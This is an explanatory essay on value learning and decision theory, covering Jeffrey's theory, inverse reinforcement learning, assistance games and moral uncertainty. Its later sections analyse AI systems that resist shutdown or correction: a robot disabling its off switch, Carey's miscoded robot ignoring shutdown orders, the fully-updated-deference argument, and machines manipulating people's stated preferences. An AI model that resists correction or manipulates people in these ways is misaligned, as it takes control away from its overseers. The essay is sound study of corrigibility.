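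The mathematician Ethan Bolker showed when preferences between propositions have this form. His axioms include a test of equal probability. Suppose a person likes A and B equally and likes C either more or less than them, and no two of the three can be true together. If she likes "A or C" as much as "B or C", then A and B must be equally probable, since each has the same weight when averaged with C. The axioms require the test to give the same result for every such C.

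Bolker also proved that such preferences usually fit more than one pair of probabilities and values. Given P and V, another pair describes the same preferences if and only if, for some numbers a, b, c and d,

P′ = P(cV + d)  and  V′ = (aV + b) / (cV + d)

These numbers must meet three conditions. The quantity ad − bc must be positive, so that better propositions stay better. For every proposition that could be true, cV + d must be positive, so that no probability becomes zero or negative. And cV + d must equal 1 for the proposition that is certain to be true, so that its probability stays at 1. (Bolker's proof that there are no other pairs assumes that every proposition can be divided further, as swimming can be divided into swimming with and without cramp.)

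For example, take three possible worlds and let a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1:

| World | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.667 |
| Middling | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |

All three conditions hold, since ad − bc is 1, cV + d is 1.5, 1 and 0.5 in the three worlds, and cV + d is 1 for the certain proposition because the average value of the worlds is 0. Under the new description she is more optimistic, and would gain less from the good world and lose more in the bad one, but her preferences are the same. The value of "good or middling" falls from 0.333 to 0.286 and that of "middling or bad" from −0.333 to −0.4, while "good or bad" is still worth exactly as much as the middling world.

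This freedom is narrower than the one in the rescaling result, where the weights could be anything. Here the weight on a proposition depends on its value, so two propositions with the same value get the same weight. If a proposition is as good as the certain one, its weight is 1 and its probability cannot change. A person who doesn't care how a coin lands therefore has only one possible credence in heads. As in Tsakas's drug trial, people's beliefs are easiest to find out when they have no stake in the matter.

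The freedom disappears if V has no upper or lower limit. Any nonzero c, however small, would then make cV + d negative for some sufficiently good or bad proposition, so c has to be 0, d has to be 1, and the probabilities cannot change. Broome points out that nobody has given an intuitive account of what preferences must be like for this to happen.

He also explains why Savage gets a more definite answer. Savage asks people to rank even impossible acts, whereas Jeffrey asks only about propositions as the person believes them to be, with their actual causes and probabilities. *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (Samet and Schmeidler, 2018) shows what else we would need to know to get an answer as definite as Savage's. Suppose a researcher has sent a paper to a journal, which may accept it, ask for revisions or reject it. Her wishes about events determine how likely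 she thinks it is that Alice was the referee if the paper is accepted, but not how likely she thinks acceptance is. If we also know what she would wish for after choosing other acts, her probabilities and utilities become unique. The proof assumes that once the journal has accepted the paper, nothing else about the world matters to her, so it too rules out state-dependent utility.

### Whether the two are meaningless apart

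Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, takes Jeffrey's theory to suggest that probability and utility are "inextricably intertwined, and meaningless in isolation". His essay *probability is real and value is complex* develops an idea of his colleague Scott Garrabrant, who built on an observation that Vladimir Nesov made in 2009. The essay represents each proposition as an arrow that goes P to the right and P × V upwards, so the arrow's slope is the proposition's value. Joining two incompatible propositions with "or" adds their arrows. Turning all the arrows through the same small angle changes the probabilities and values but not the order of the slopes.

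Demski's example has an agent at a fork in the road. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city worth 1 and the right path to bandits worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village worth 0.5 and the left path to a swamp worth −0.5. The agent considers both worlds, and both of its own choices, equally likely, so going left is worth 0.25 and going right −0.25. Rotating its probabilities and utilities together by 30 degrees makes going left worth about 0.97 and going right about 0.29, so the agent still goes left. But it now has the strange belief that, if it goes left, it is 75% likely to be in Right World, where the left path leads to the swamp.

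A commenter asked how the choice of a path could be connected with a hidden fact about the world. Demski agreed that this was weird, but thought that axioms such as Savage's, which exclude it, were "cheating". Philosophers have a similar complaint about Jeffrey's theory in general. Broome discusses a case in which two selfish twins who think alike each choose to be nice or nasty. They get 5 each if both are nice and 1 each if both are nasty. If only one is nasty, she gets 7 and the other gets nothing. In Jeffrey's theory, being nice has the higher value, because it is evidence that the other twin will be nice too. But each twin gets more by being nasty, whatever the other does. Broome concludes that Jeffrey's theory may be a poor guide to decisions but still a good account of what news to hope for.

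The strange beliefs at the fork also suggest a way to get rid of the ambiguity. Most of us would insist that an agent's choice of path has no bearing on which world is real. With Demski's numbers, d has to be 1, and independence between path and world then requires

(1 + c)(1 + 0.5c) = (1 − c)(1 − 0.5c)

which is true only if c = 0. The original probabilities are then the only ones possible. Knowledge about what causes what can therefore separate beliefs from values even within Jeffrey's theory, although preferences alone do not supply it.

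Another commenter compared the turning of the arrows to a common practice in finance. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a recession, and an extra dollar is worth twice as much to investors in a recession as otherwise. They will pay about 33 cents for a ticket that yields $1 in a recession. Traders can call 33% the "risk-neutral probability" of a recession and then treat every dollar as equally valuable, which makes pricing easier. A forecast of how many firms will close should still use 20%.

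Demski also uses Jeffrey's theory to argue against the idea that an agent needs a utility function over complete worlds. He thinks people can compare events fairly easily, but that comparing entire descriptions of the world is close to impossible. If the function had to take the position of every particle as input, it would also need a method for finding beauty or happiness among the particles, and an agent that hadn't yet learned physics could not state its goals.

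A utility function over complete histories may also be impossible to compute. For example, an agent might get a utility of 10 if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. No program can calculate the utility of a history in which the agent never presses the button, because however many days the program checks, the agent might press it on the next one. But the agent can estimate the value of its situation without evaluating whole histories. It might begin with a probability of 1/2 that it will ever press the button, including 1/4 that it will do so on the first day. If that day passes without a press, the probability falls to 1/3, and the value of its situation falls from 0 to about −3.3. Demski calls his position orthodox because the agent's estimates still obey the rules of expected utility. He denies only that they must be derived from a utility function over complete worlds.

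A critic replied that a utility function need not mention particles, because it could describe the world in terms of people and other everyday things. Jeffrey's theory also doesn't explain how an agent should revise its values when its concepts change. And the estimates can be impossible to compute. For example, if the button is connected to a randomly chosen program and is pressed only when that program stops, no general method gives the probability of a press. Demski's argument removes one reason to think that an AI's values must be a function over complete worlds, but it leaves open how an agent would get its estimates of value or keep them consistent.

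Commenters also objected that probability is used outside decisions, in learning and reasoning. One preferred the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who, like Cox, justified the rules of probability without utility. In the weather example, suppose a forecast is four times as likely before rain as before dry weather. The person's credence in rain rises to 0.8 on the 50–50 description and to about 0.94 on the 80–20 description. In both cases the forecast changes her credences but not her utilities, so the two quantities have different functions.

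Her choices still fit both descriptions, however, because under either one a unit of the prize in rain now counts for four times as much as a unit in dry weather. Learning shows that she needs two quantities, but not how large each was. To work that out, an observer needs a further assumption, such as that she is calibrated. If it rained on about half of many similar days, a calibrated person would have had a credence of 0.5, not 0.8.

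Learning does more to distinguish April from Autumn, because their views match only on the value of one project. Suppose both hear of a result that is 100 times as likely if the research is going to work. April's credence rises from 10% to about 92%, and it cannot go much higher. Autumn's rises from 0.01% to about 1%. April now expects the research to save about 9 billion lives and Autumn expects it to save about 99 billion, so April would instead fund a rival project expected to save 50 billion, but Autumn would not.

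This comparison assumes that their values stay fixed while they learn. But Autumn changed her values after hearing moral arguments, and people often do. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) extend Jeffrey's framework to people who refine their values as well as their beliefs, and prove that refining values can be worthwhile for much the same reason that gaining information is. So if someone changes course after a long conversation, an observer can't assume that she learned a fact, because her values may have changed.

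### When people make mistakes

So far, the person has always chosen what is best according to her own beliefs and values. But real people miscalculate, forget and give in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "planner" for everything that turns a person's wants into behaviour, including her false beliefs. The planner is a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy, which specifies what she would do in every situation. To find out what she wants, a learner has to split her policy into a planner and a reward function.

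Consider a man who buys a lottery ticket every week. He may want money and overestimate his chances, or he may know the odds and enjoy the draw. There are also absurd ways to split his policy:

- He wants nothing, and his planner produces this policy whatever the reward function is.
- He gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what he does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and he always takes the largest immediate reward.
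- He gets −1 for doing exactly what he does and 0 for anything else, and he always takes the smallest immediate reward.

Preferring simple explanations would not exclude the absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running a pair's planner on its reward function reproduces the man's policy, so no pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each absurd pair consists of the policy and a few short instructions, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of the man's wants and weaknesses is more complex.

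Opposite values can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a man wants money and plans imperfectly. If we reverse the reward function, so that he hates money, and also reverse the planner, so that he pursues the opposite of what he wants, the two reversals cancel and his behaviour stays the same. They add almost nothing to the length of the program that describes him, so simplicity gives no good reason to believe that he likes money.

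Like Solomonoff induction, these results depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language and call this part of the argument semi-formal. Their more basic claim, that any reward function fits any policy under some planner, holds without that assumption. They combine it with an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the learner does on the man's behalf, there is some reward function by which it loses at least half as much value as the worst possible policy would lose.

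That is a worst case, and Armstrong and Mindermann do not deny that people work out what others want every day. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that humans share assumptions they don't get from observing behaviour alone. One might be that a man who regrets his ticket every Sunday made a mistake when he bought it. An AI's designers would have to give it such assumptions, or a way to acquire them. Scanning the man's brain would not remove this need, because somebody would still have to say which processes in it count as wanting and which as error.

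### What inverse reinforcement learning can recover

Inverse reinforcement learning attempts to infer a reward function from examples of behaviour. Its usual methods assume a model of people's mistakes, in which people are noisily rational and choose each act with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Worse mistakes are therefore rarer. The methods also commonly assume that the person knows how likely each act is to lead to each new situation. This amounts to assuming that her beliefs are correct, so the learner no longer has to decide whether her beliefs or her values explain her behaviour. If she does have a false belief, the learner will mistake it for a preference. For example, a man who overestimates his chances of winning a lottery will look like someone who enjoys lotteries. Armstrong and Mindermann note that systematic errors cause such methods to give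 wrong results, and that some researchers have therefore modelled particular biases, such as excessive discounting of the future.

Even with these assumptions, behaviour leaves a good deal open. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the main theorem. Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking act a in situation s, let β be the weight of a reward that comes one step later, and let Φ be any bounded function that gives each situation a number. Then the reward function

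r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β × (expected Φ of the next situation)

produces exactly the same behaviour as r, and only reward functions related in this way do so. Engineers call the added terms "potential shaping". More data of the same kind cannot remove the ambiguity.

Suppose a commuter often stops at a café on her way to work, and β is 0.9. Let Φ be 10 for the café and 0 everywhere else. The new reward function subtracts 9 when she enters the café and adds 10 when she leaves. The 10 comes one step later, so it is worth 9 to her when she decides whether to enter, which cancels the 9 subtracted. We therefore cannot tell from her route whether she enjoys being in the café or enjoys leaving it.

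*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward function that fits a noisily rational policy. Each is the logarithm of the probability of each act, plus any shaping terms. To choose among these functions, the paper assumes that the true one has a simple structure, such as being zero almost everywhere. One could instead assume that rewards depend only on the situation and not on the act. According to the lecture note, this determines the reward function up to an added constant, provided that the way acts lead to new situations rules out shaping terms that also depend only on the situation.

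The ambiguity is harmless while the commuter's surroundings stay the same. But suppose roadworks send her straight to the office half the times she sets out for the café. A learner that had learned the altered reward function would still subtract 9 each time she set out, but would add the later reward only half the time. It would wrongly calculate that setting out for the café was no longer worthwhile.

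Observing behaviour before and after a change in the surroundings can also help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that a learner that observes someone in several environments can apply the reward function it infers to new ones, even if it never finds the exact function. The environments have to differ enough that the effects of acts in one are not just a mixture of their effects in the others. This variety deals with shaping, but not with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

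If the person is responding to somebody else, the learner may need to see the other party change as well. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a learner trying to infer a follower's reward function from the strategies of a leader and the follower. If the learner sees only one fixed pair of strategies, it may be unable to recover the follower's exact rewards. The paper therefore sets the weaker goal of finding a reward function that leads to nearly the same responses as the true one, and shows that a single fixed pair can be insufficient even for that.

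*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the shaping theorem to continuous situations and acts. It also shows that the learner can assign any rewards to situations the person has no chance of reaching and still fit her behaviour equally well. The commuter's habits give no information about a town that no road reaches. An AI that could build the road would have to learn her opinion of the town some other way.

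## Treating the right values as an unknown with a probability

Because behaviour alone rarely singles out one utility function, a machine may have to act while several remain possible. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) calls machines designed to do this value learners. Dewey proposed them as an alternative to reinforcement learning, which in his view can only produce agents that aim to maximise expected reward, a goal that does not match what people want.

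A value learner rates an act by this formula:

EU(act) = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(wᵢ | act) × P(Uⱼ | wᵢ) × Uⱼ(wᵢ)

The first factor is the probability that the act leads to world wᵢ. The second is the probability that Uⱼ is the correct utility function if wᵢ is the real world, and the third is how good wᵢ is according to Uⱼ. The designers no longer have to write down the utility function, but they have to write the second factor, which is a rule for what counts as evidence about it. This rule contains the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found necessary.

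Suppose a machine is about to paint a woman's room, and it gives equal probability to her wanting blue and her wanting green. The right colour is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Painting the room blue without asking is worth 0.5. If the machine asks, it expects her to name the colour she really wants 90% of the time. In a world where she says "blue" and gets blue, the function that favours blue has a probability of 0.9 and rates the result at 1. The same holds for green, so asking first is worth 0.9. (A machine that already had blue paint might instead talk her into saying "blue", a kind of manipulation that Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, analyses.)

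### Assistance games

Dewey's formula describes a single agent. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on one or more numbers, θ. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a prior over it and learns from what she does. The robot's goal is always to get reward for her, so it does not adopt her desires as its own. If it sees that she wants coffee in the morning, it should bring her coffee, not want coffee itself.

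Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person simply pursues her own goals while the robot watches. In an assistance game, she has a reason to teach the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

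Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. If she makes two staples, the robot will infer that she favours staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint plan, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554, and the robot interprets her choice accordingly. A robot that assumed she was maximising only her immediate reward would misinterpret her choice.

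For nearly a decade, researchers solved assistance games only in very small settings, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger game in a simplified version of the building game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person sees the blueprint. Both can place and break blocks in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each correct action adds 1 to their score and each incorrect one subtracts 1. If the assistant gives a block a probability p of being correct, placing it changes the score by an expected p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so a guess raises the expected score immediately only when p is above one half.

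A standard reinforcement learning method did badly at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, and it learned to build almost nothing. The AssistanceZero method trains a network to predict the goal and the person's next actions, then plans with these predictions using a search procedure. It also needs a model of how people build, so Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions by five people. Models that assumed near-optimal play predicted real players poorly. The most useful models combined imitation of the recordings with some planning.

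With one of these simulated people, the assistant built about 26% of each house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert, much as companies first train chatbots on example answers, built about 3% and saved about four actions. Real participants then built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone and with each of three helpers. On a five-point scale, they rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 and a human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. When that assistant had built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

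This is good evidence that a machine can plan usefully while uncertain which of a very large number of possible goals is the right one. But the game made the problem easier in other ways. Each goal was a house similar to those in training, the person knew exactly what she wanted, and a mistake affected only one block. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare their assistant with one trained fully on human comparisons, because that method is hard to apply to single moves in a shared game. They suggest that a language model could learn in a similar way by talking to a simulated user whose task it doesn't know, which should give it a reason to ask clarifying questions.

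### The off switch

Assistance games attracted attention in AI safety for what they imply about switching a machine off. A machine with almost any fixed goal has a reason to keep running, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the goal would change this. The robot in their model can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to press the off switch. The model assigns a value of 0 to the robot being off.

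Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.6 to the act being worth +10 to the person and 0.4 to its being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits and the person never errs, she allows the act when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore prefers to let her decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person is rational, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. Her decision gives the robot information, and when waiting loses nothing, that information can't lower expected utility.

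Now suppose she makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the act is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Waiting is worth more than acting, which is worth 2, only if e is below 0.4. At an error rate of 0.5, her decision is no better than a coin toss and waiting is worth 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a switch that somebody presses at random to a lightning strike, which a robot has good reason to guard against.

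The threshold of 0.4 is the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts. With these stakes, a robot that leans towards acting defers only to someone who errs less often than it would. If it is 95% confident that the act is good, it stops deferring once her error rate reaches 5%. If it is certain, it disables the switch when there is any chance that she will make a mistake. Sometimes we would want this, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool.

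They also consider a noisily rational person. She allows an act of value U with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms and a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 10, she errs about 27% of the time when the stakes are 10 and about 5% of the time when they are 30. The model thus assumes that she errs least when the stakes are highest, which is plausible for everyday choices but doubtful for an AI's unfamiliar plans. Later work, including *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), relaxes this model of mistakes.

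Designers might try to keep the robot deferential by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. Suppose the evidence supports 95% confidence, but they program the robot to use 60%, and the person errs 30% of the time. The robot will wait, because it values waiting at 3 and acting at 2. At 95%, though, waiting is worth 6.5 and acting 9, so waiting loses 2.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this kind of loss grows when the robot has more acts to choose from.

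### What the robot knows and what its designers got wrong

In the original game the person knows everything the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, meant for 1.0, or modern code, meant for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

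| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for her decision, her best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So an AI that perfectly shares the interests of a perfectly rational person can still do best by sometimes acting without asking her.

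If the AI could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and the average payoff would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer without lowering the average payoff. But in some games, giving the person more information, or giving the two of them a limited channel for messages, makes the best AI defer less often. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions under which an agent in an assistance game will shut down whenever it is certain that an attentive person would ask it to. Two of these are that the agent knows what the person has observed and that she never asks for a shutdown needlessly.

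A more serious worry is that the designers will make a mistake in the robot's prior or in the reward function that θ feeds into. Carey (2017) gives an example in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL is the original abbreviation for assistance games). An act is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the act is worth either 2 or −50. A safe alternative is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error has reversed a sign, and the robot values the act at 2 + 52θ, either 2 or 54.

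Anything the person says can only inform the robot about θ, and the faulty robot prefers the act whatever θ is, so it ignores an order to shut down. The faulty function and a θ of 1 occur together 5% of the time, which lowers the average by 2.5. In the other 95% of cases the robot can gain at most 2, so the average cannot rise above −0.6 whatever orders she gives.

Carey compares this with a robot that must shut down when told to, whatever it calculates. The person can then order the safe alternative and, if the robot disobeys, shut it down, which gives an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Even this fails if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the point where the person could stop it. The theorem about the off switch is still correct, but it assumes that the robot's probabilities are right. Carey argues that a value learner would accept correction of any possible mistake only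 if its designers made it uncertain about everything that could matter, which is far beyond practical computation.

### The objection from full updating

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge an important limitation of the off-switch game: the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. In the earlier example, where the act is worth +10 or −10, waiting is worth 5.5 if the person errs 5% of the time. But if the robot could disable the switch, study her for a week and then decide for itself with an error rate of 1%, doing so would be worth 5.9, so the robot would disable the switch.

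The essay *Problem of fully updated deference*, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, develops this into a general objection to the hope that uncertainty about values will make AI accept correction. An uncertain AI might agree to be shut down because people know something about the right values that it does not. But it would usually do better by first learning what they know and then pursuing those values itself, with its greater abilities. A sufficiently intelligent AI would foresee this and have a reason to resist shutdown while it was still uncertain.

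Designers could try to block this plan by making the AI believe that watching people won't tell it which values are right, but that would also remove its reason to defer to people. It defers because it expects people to act in ways that serve the right values, and if they do, their behaviour is evidence of what those values are.

Some uncertainty may still remain after the AI has learned all it can. Suppose it is left with a probability p for U1 and 1 − p for U2, and no observation could change these figures. The second factor in Dewey's formula is then the same in every world, and the formula becomes

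EU(act) = Σᵢ P(wᵢ | act) × [pU1(wᵢ) + (1 − p)U2(wᵢ)]

The expression in square brackets is an ordinary utility function. An AI certain of this mixture would make the same choice as the uncertain one in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the same for their office-supplies robot. Once the person has had her turn, the robot can do no better than act as though θ equalled its average estimate. If that average is ½, it makes 50 paperclips and 50 staples, as would a robot certain that she valued them equally.

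Such an AI gains nothing from an off switch. If the act is worth 2 on its average and the chance that someone presses the switch is q, waiting is worth 2(1 − q). A press can only reduce the AI's utility, because the AI no longer learns anything from it. The essay gives the example of an AI that thinks the right goal is either paperclips or staples. It might fill half the universe with each, since that would probably score better on its average than anything people would do.

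None of this would be a problem if the AI's final values were right, because people would then have little need to stop it. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the dispute between Yudkowsky's institute and the Berkeley centre where much of the work on assistance games began, accepts this. It says that anyone who knew how to write a prior that would reliably lead to the right values could simply build an AI with it. The danger comes from a prior that leaves the right values out. The essay gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but is unsure what that colour is. The AI might ask, watch and accept correction about the colour, but no evidence would persuade it that people don't want paperclips.

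The objection is therefore strongest against the idea that value uncertainty is a safety mechanism in its own right, one that would save us from a badly chosen prior. It is weaker against using uncertainty to learn values from a good prior, or using it in systems that still have much to learn and few ways to learn it without us. The essay on updated deference suggests looking for an AI that could believe its own reasoning about values would end up wrong even after considering all the evidence, including the evidence that people wanted to shut it down. Nobody has shown how to build one, and it is difficult because an agent that expected to be wrong in a known direction would already have corrected for it.

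### Putting the candidates in common units

The formula also assumes that the numbers from different utility functions are comparable. Doubling a utility function changes no decision for an agent that uses it alone, but it can change decisions in a mixture. Suppose a machine assigns 60% probability to U1, under which act A has utility 1 and act B has utility 0, and 40% to U2, under which A has utility 0 and B has utility 1. The expected utility is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the machine chooses A. If we double the numbers in U2, B's expected utility rises to 0.8 and the machine chooses B, although U2 still describes the same preferences.

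Doubling U2 has the same effect on choices as keeping it fixed and raising its probability from 40% to about 57%. The rescaling problem therefore also arises in the AI's own reasoning, where a 40% probability has no definite effect on choice until somebody fixes the units. Assistance games fix them by assumption. In the office-supplies example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, so the two values always add up to 1. This settles how much weight a robot should give each possible customer.

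Candidates as different as two theories of ethics may have no natural unit in common. Philosophers have studied this problem as part of moral uncertainty. They call the value a theory gives to an act its "choiceworthiness". The direct counterpart of Dewey's formula is to choose the act with the highest average choiceworthiness, weighted by one's credence in each theory. A theory that uses very large numbers can then dominate even if it has little credence. For example, a theory that rates torture at minus a million will outweigh almost anything else, even at a credence of 1%. Philosophers call this fanaticism.

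Several methods avoid using the theories' raw numbers, but these methods can give different answers. Suppose a machine is advising a town on what to do with a wood. It assigns a probability of 60% to U1, which counts only housing, and 40% to U2, which counts only wildlife.

| Option | U1 | U2 | Raw average | Average on 0–1 scales | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build throughout | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
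| Build along the edge | 9 | 60 | 29.4 | 0.78 | 1.0 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.8 |

Leaving the wood alone has the highest raw average, mainly because U2 happens to use bigger numbers. With normalisation, which here means first rescaling each function so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1, building along the edge scores highest. Rescaling them to equal variance, another common proposal, gives the same answer here. The Borda count uses only the rankings. When each function's points are weighted by its credence, building throughout gets the highest count.

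Normalisation takes account of how much better one option is than another, which the vote ignores. Moving from the first option to the second lowers U1 very little and raises U2 a great deal. But the result depends on which options are on the list. Suppose we add burning the wood down, which scores 0 on U1 and −900 on U2. On U2's new 0–1 scale, the three original options get 0.90, 0.96 and 1. Building throughout now averages 0.96 and building along the edge about 0.92, so adding an option that nobody would choose has changed the recommendation.

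The Borda count has a similar weakness. If we add a slightly worse version of building along the edge, both functions rank it just below the original. Building along the edge then gets 2 points and building throughout gets 1.8, so the winner changes. Reworded answers cause the same problem for reward models. Voting is still useful when a theory provides only a ranking, with no distances to normalise. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord therefore recommend averaging where the units are comparable, normalising to equal variance where they are not, and using a Borda count for theories that only rank.

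Nick Bostrom and Ord suggested a parliament instead. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates negotiate as though an option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes. Without a deal over the wood, there would be a 60% chance of building throughout and a 40% chance of leaving it alone. That gamble is worth 6 on U1's scale and 40 on U2's. Building along the edge is worth 9 and 60, so both sides would accept it. Each side uses only its own scale, so nobody has to compare units, and a theory cannot dominate just because its numbers are large.

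More than one deal may be acceptable. A larger development along the edge, worth 9.5 under U1 and 45 under U2, would also score higher than no deal under both, but U1 and U2 would rank the compromises differently. A programmer would have to choose a bargaining rule, and that choice would decide the outcome.

So none of the methods gets the relative weight of two value systems from the evidence alone. The designers have to decide it by choosing units, a normalisation or a procedure.

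### Credences that change with the situation

An AI's moral credences could come from surveys, with each theory weighted by the share of people who support it. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, object that surveys use simplified dilemmas, and that the weights should change when the AI faces a real one. Their example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin. A utilitarian calculation favours the insulin if the blockade will last, but FROBO has little time or computing power to predict that. A rule to help anyone in immediate danger needs no prediction, so it may deserve more weight here. In unfamiliar situations, rules may deserve less weight, as when a ban on vehicles in a park would keep out an ambulance.

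Szabo and Modgil therefore give each act its own set of credences. In the right-hand room, FROBO can reliably predict the result of saving the patient, so utilitarianism keeps its full weight. For the left-hand room, they apply a reliability factor of 0.1. They prove that many ways of combining theories then violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory ranks one act above another, the combined ranking does too.

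For example, suppose that utilitarianism rates the left-hand room at 10 and the right-hand room at 8, while a rule-based theory, different from FROBO's, rates them at 2 and 1. With equal credences, the right-hand room averages 4.5. If we multiply utilitarianism's credence by 0.1 for the left-hand room and rescale the two credences to add up to 1, utilitarianism gets about 0.09 and the left-hand room averages about 2.7. The right-hand room then has the higher average, although both theories rate it lower.

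Szabo and Modgil see this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. One hospital can have better survival rates than another for both mild and serious cases but a worse rate overall, because a larger share of its patients are serious cases. They conclude that the violation is not necessarily a fault and that it shows the limits of methods that ignore context.

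The analogy is less reassuring than it looks, because the reversal in the small example depends on where each theory's zero is set. If we add 8 to both of the rule-based theory's numbers, its ratings of the rooms become 10 and 9 and its preferences stay the same. The left-hand room now averages 10 and the right-hand room 8.5, so the reversal disappears. Adding a constant to a theory's numbers never changes the choice when every act has the same credences, but when credences differ from act to act, the theories need a common zero as well as common units.

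FROBO is also uncertain about the blockade, and Dewey's formula can already represent this through the probabilities of the worlds. If FROBO gives the blockade a 50% chance of ending soon, in which case the insulin would save nobody, the expected number of lives the insulin saves falls by half, and FROBO's credence in utilitarianism can stay the same. A small robot may not have time for even this calculation, and lowering the credence instead takes less computation. But that treats a doubt about the facts as a doubt about ethics, so FROBO would have to change its moral credences in response to new information about the blockade.

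## Learning values while acting on them

Someone who reasons well about facts cannot expect new evidence to push her in a direction she could name beforehand. Suppose a forecaster's credence in rain is 50%, and a barometer reading will move it to either 80% or 20%. She must think the two readings equally likely, because her present credence has to equal the average of her possible future ones:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

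If she were sure the reading would move her probability to 80%, it should already be 80%. She therefore gains nothing by picking the barometer that will give the answer she wants.

A machine that learns values while acting on them may gain from influencing what it learns, because what it learns changes how it measures its success. Armstrong points out that a machine with a good model of people could ask them leading questions, choose whom to ask, or wait until they were tired. Whether it has any reason to do so depends on how its designers connect people's answers to its values.

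### Cake or death

The standard example, "Cake or Death", is named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent thinks it equally likely that the right thing to do is to bake people cakes or to kill them. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 if it is the right thing to produce. Before acting, the agent can ask its programmer without penalty, and the answer will remove its uncertainty.

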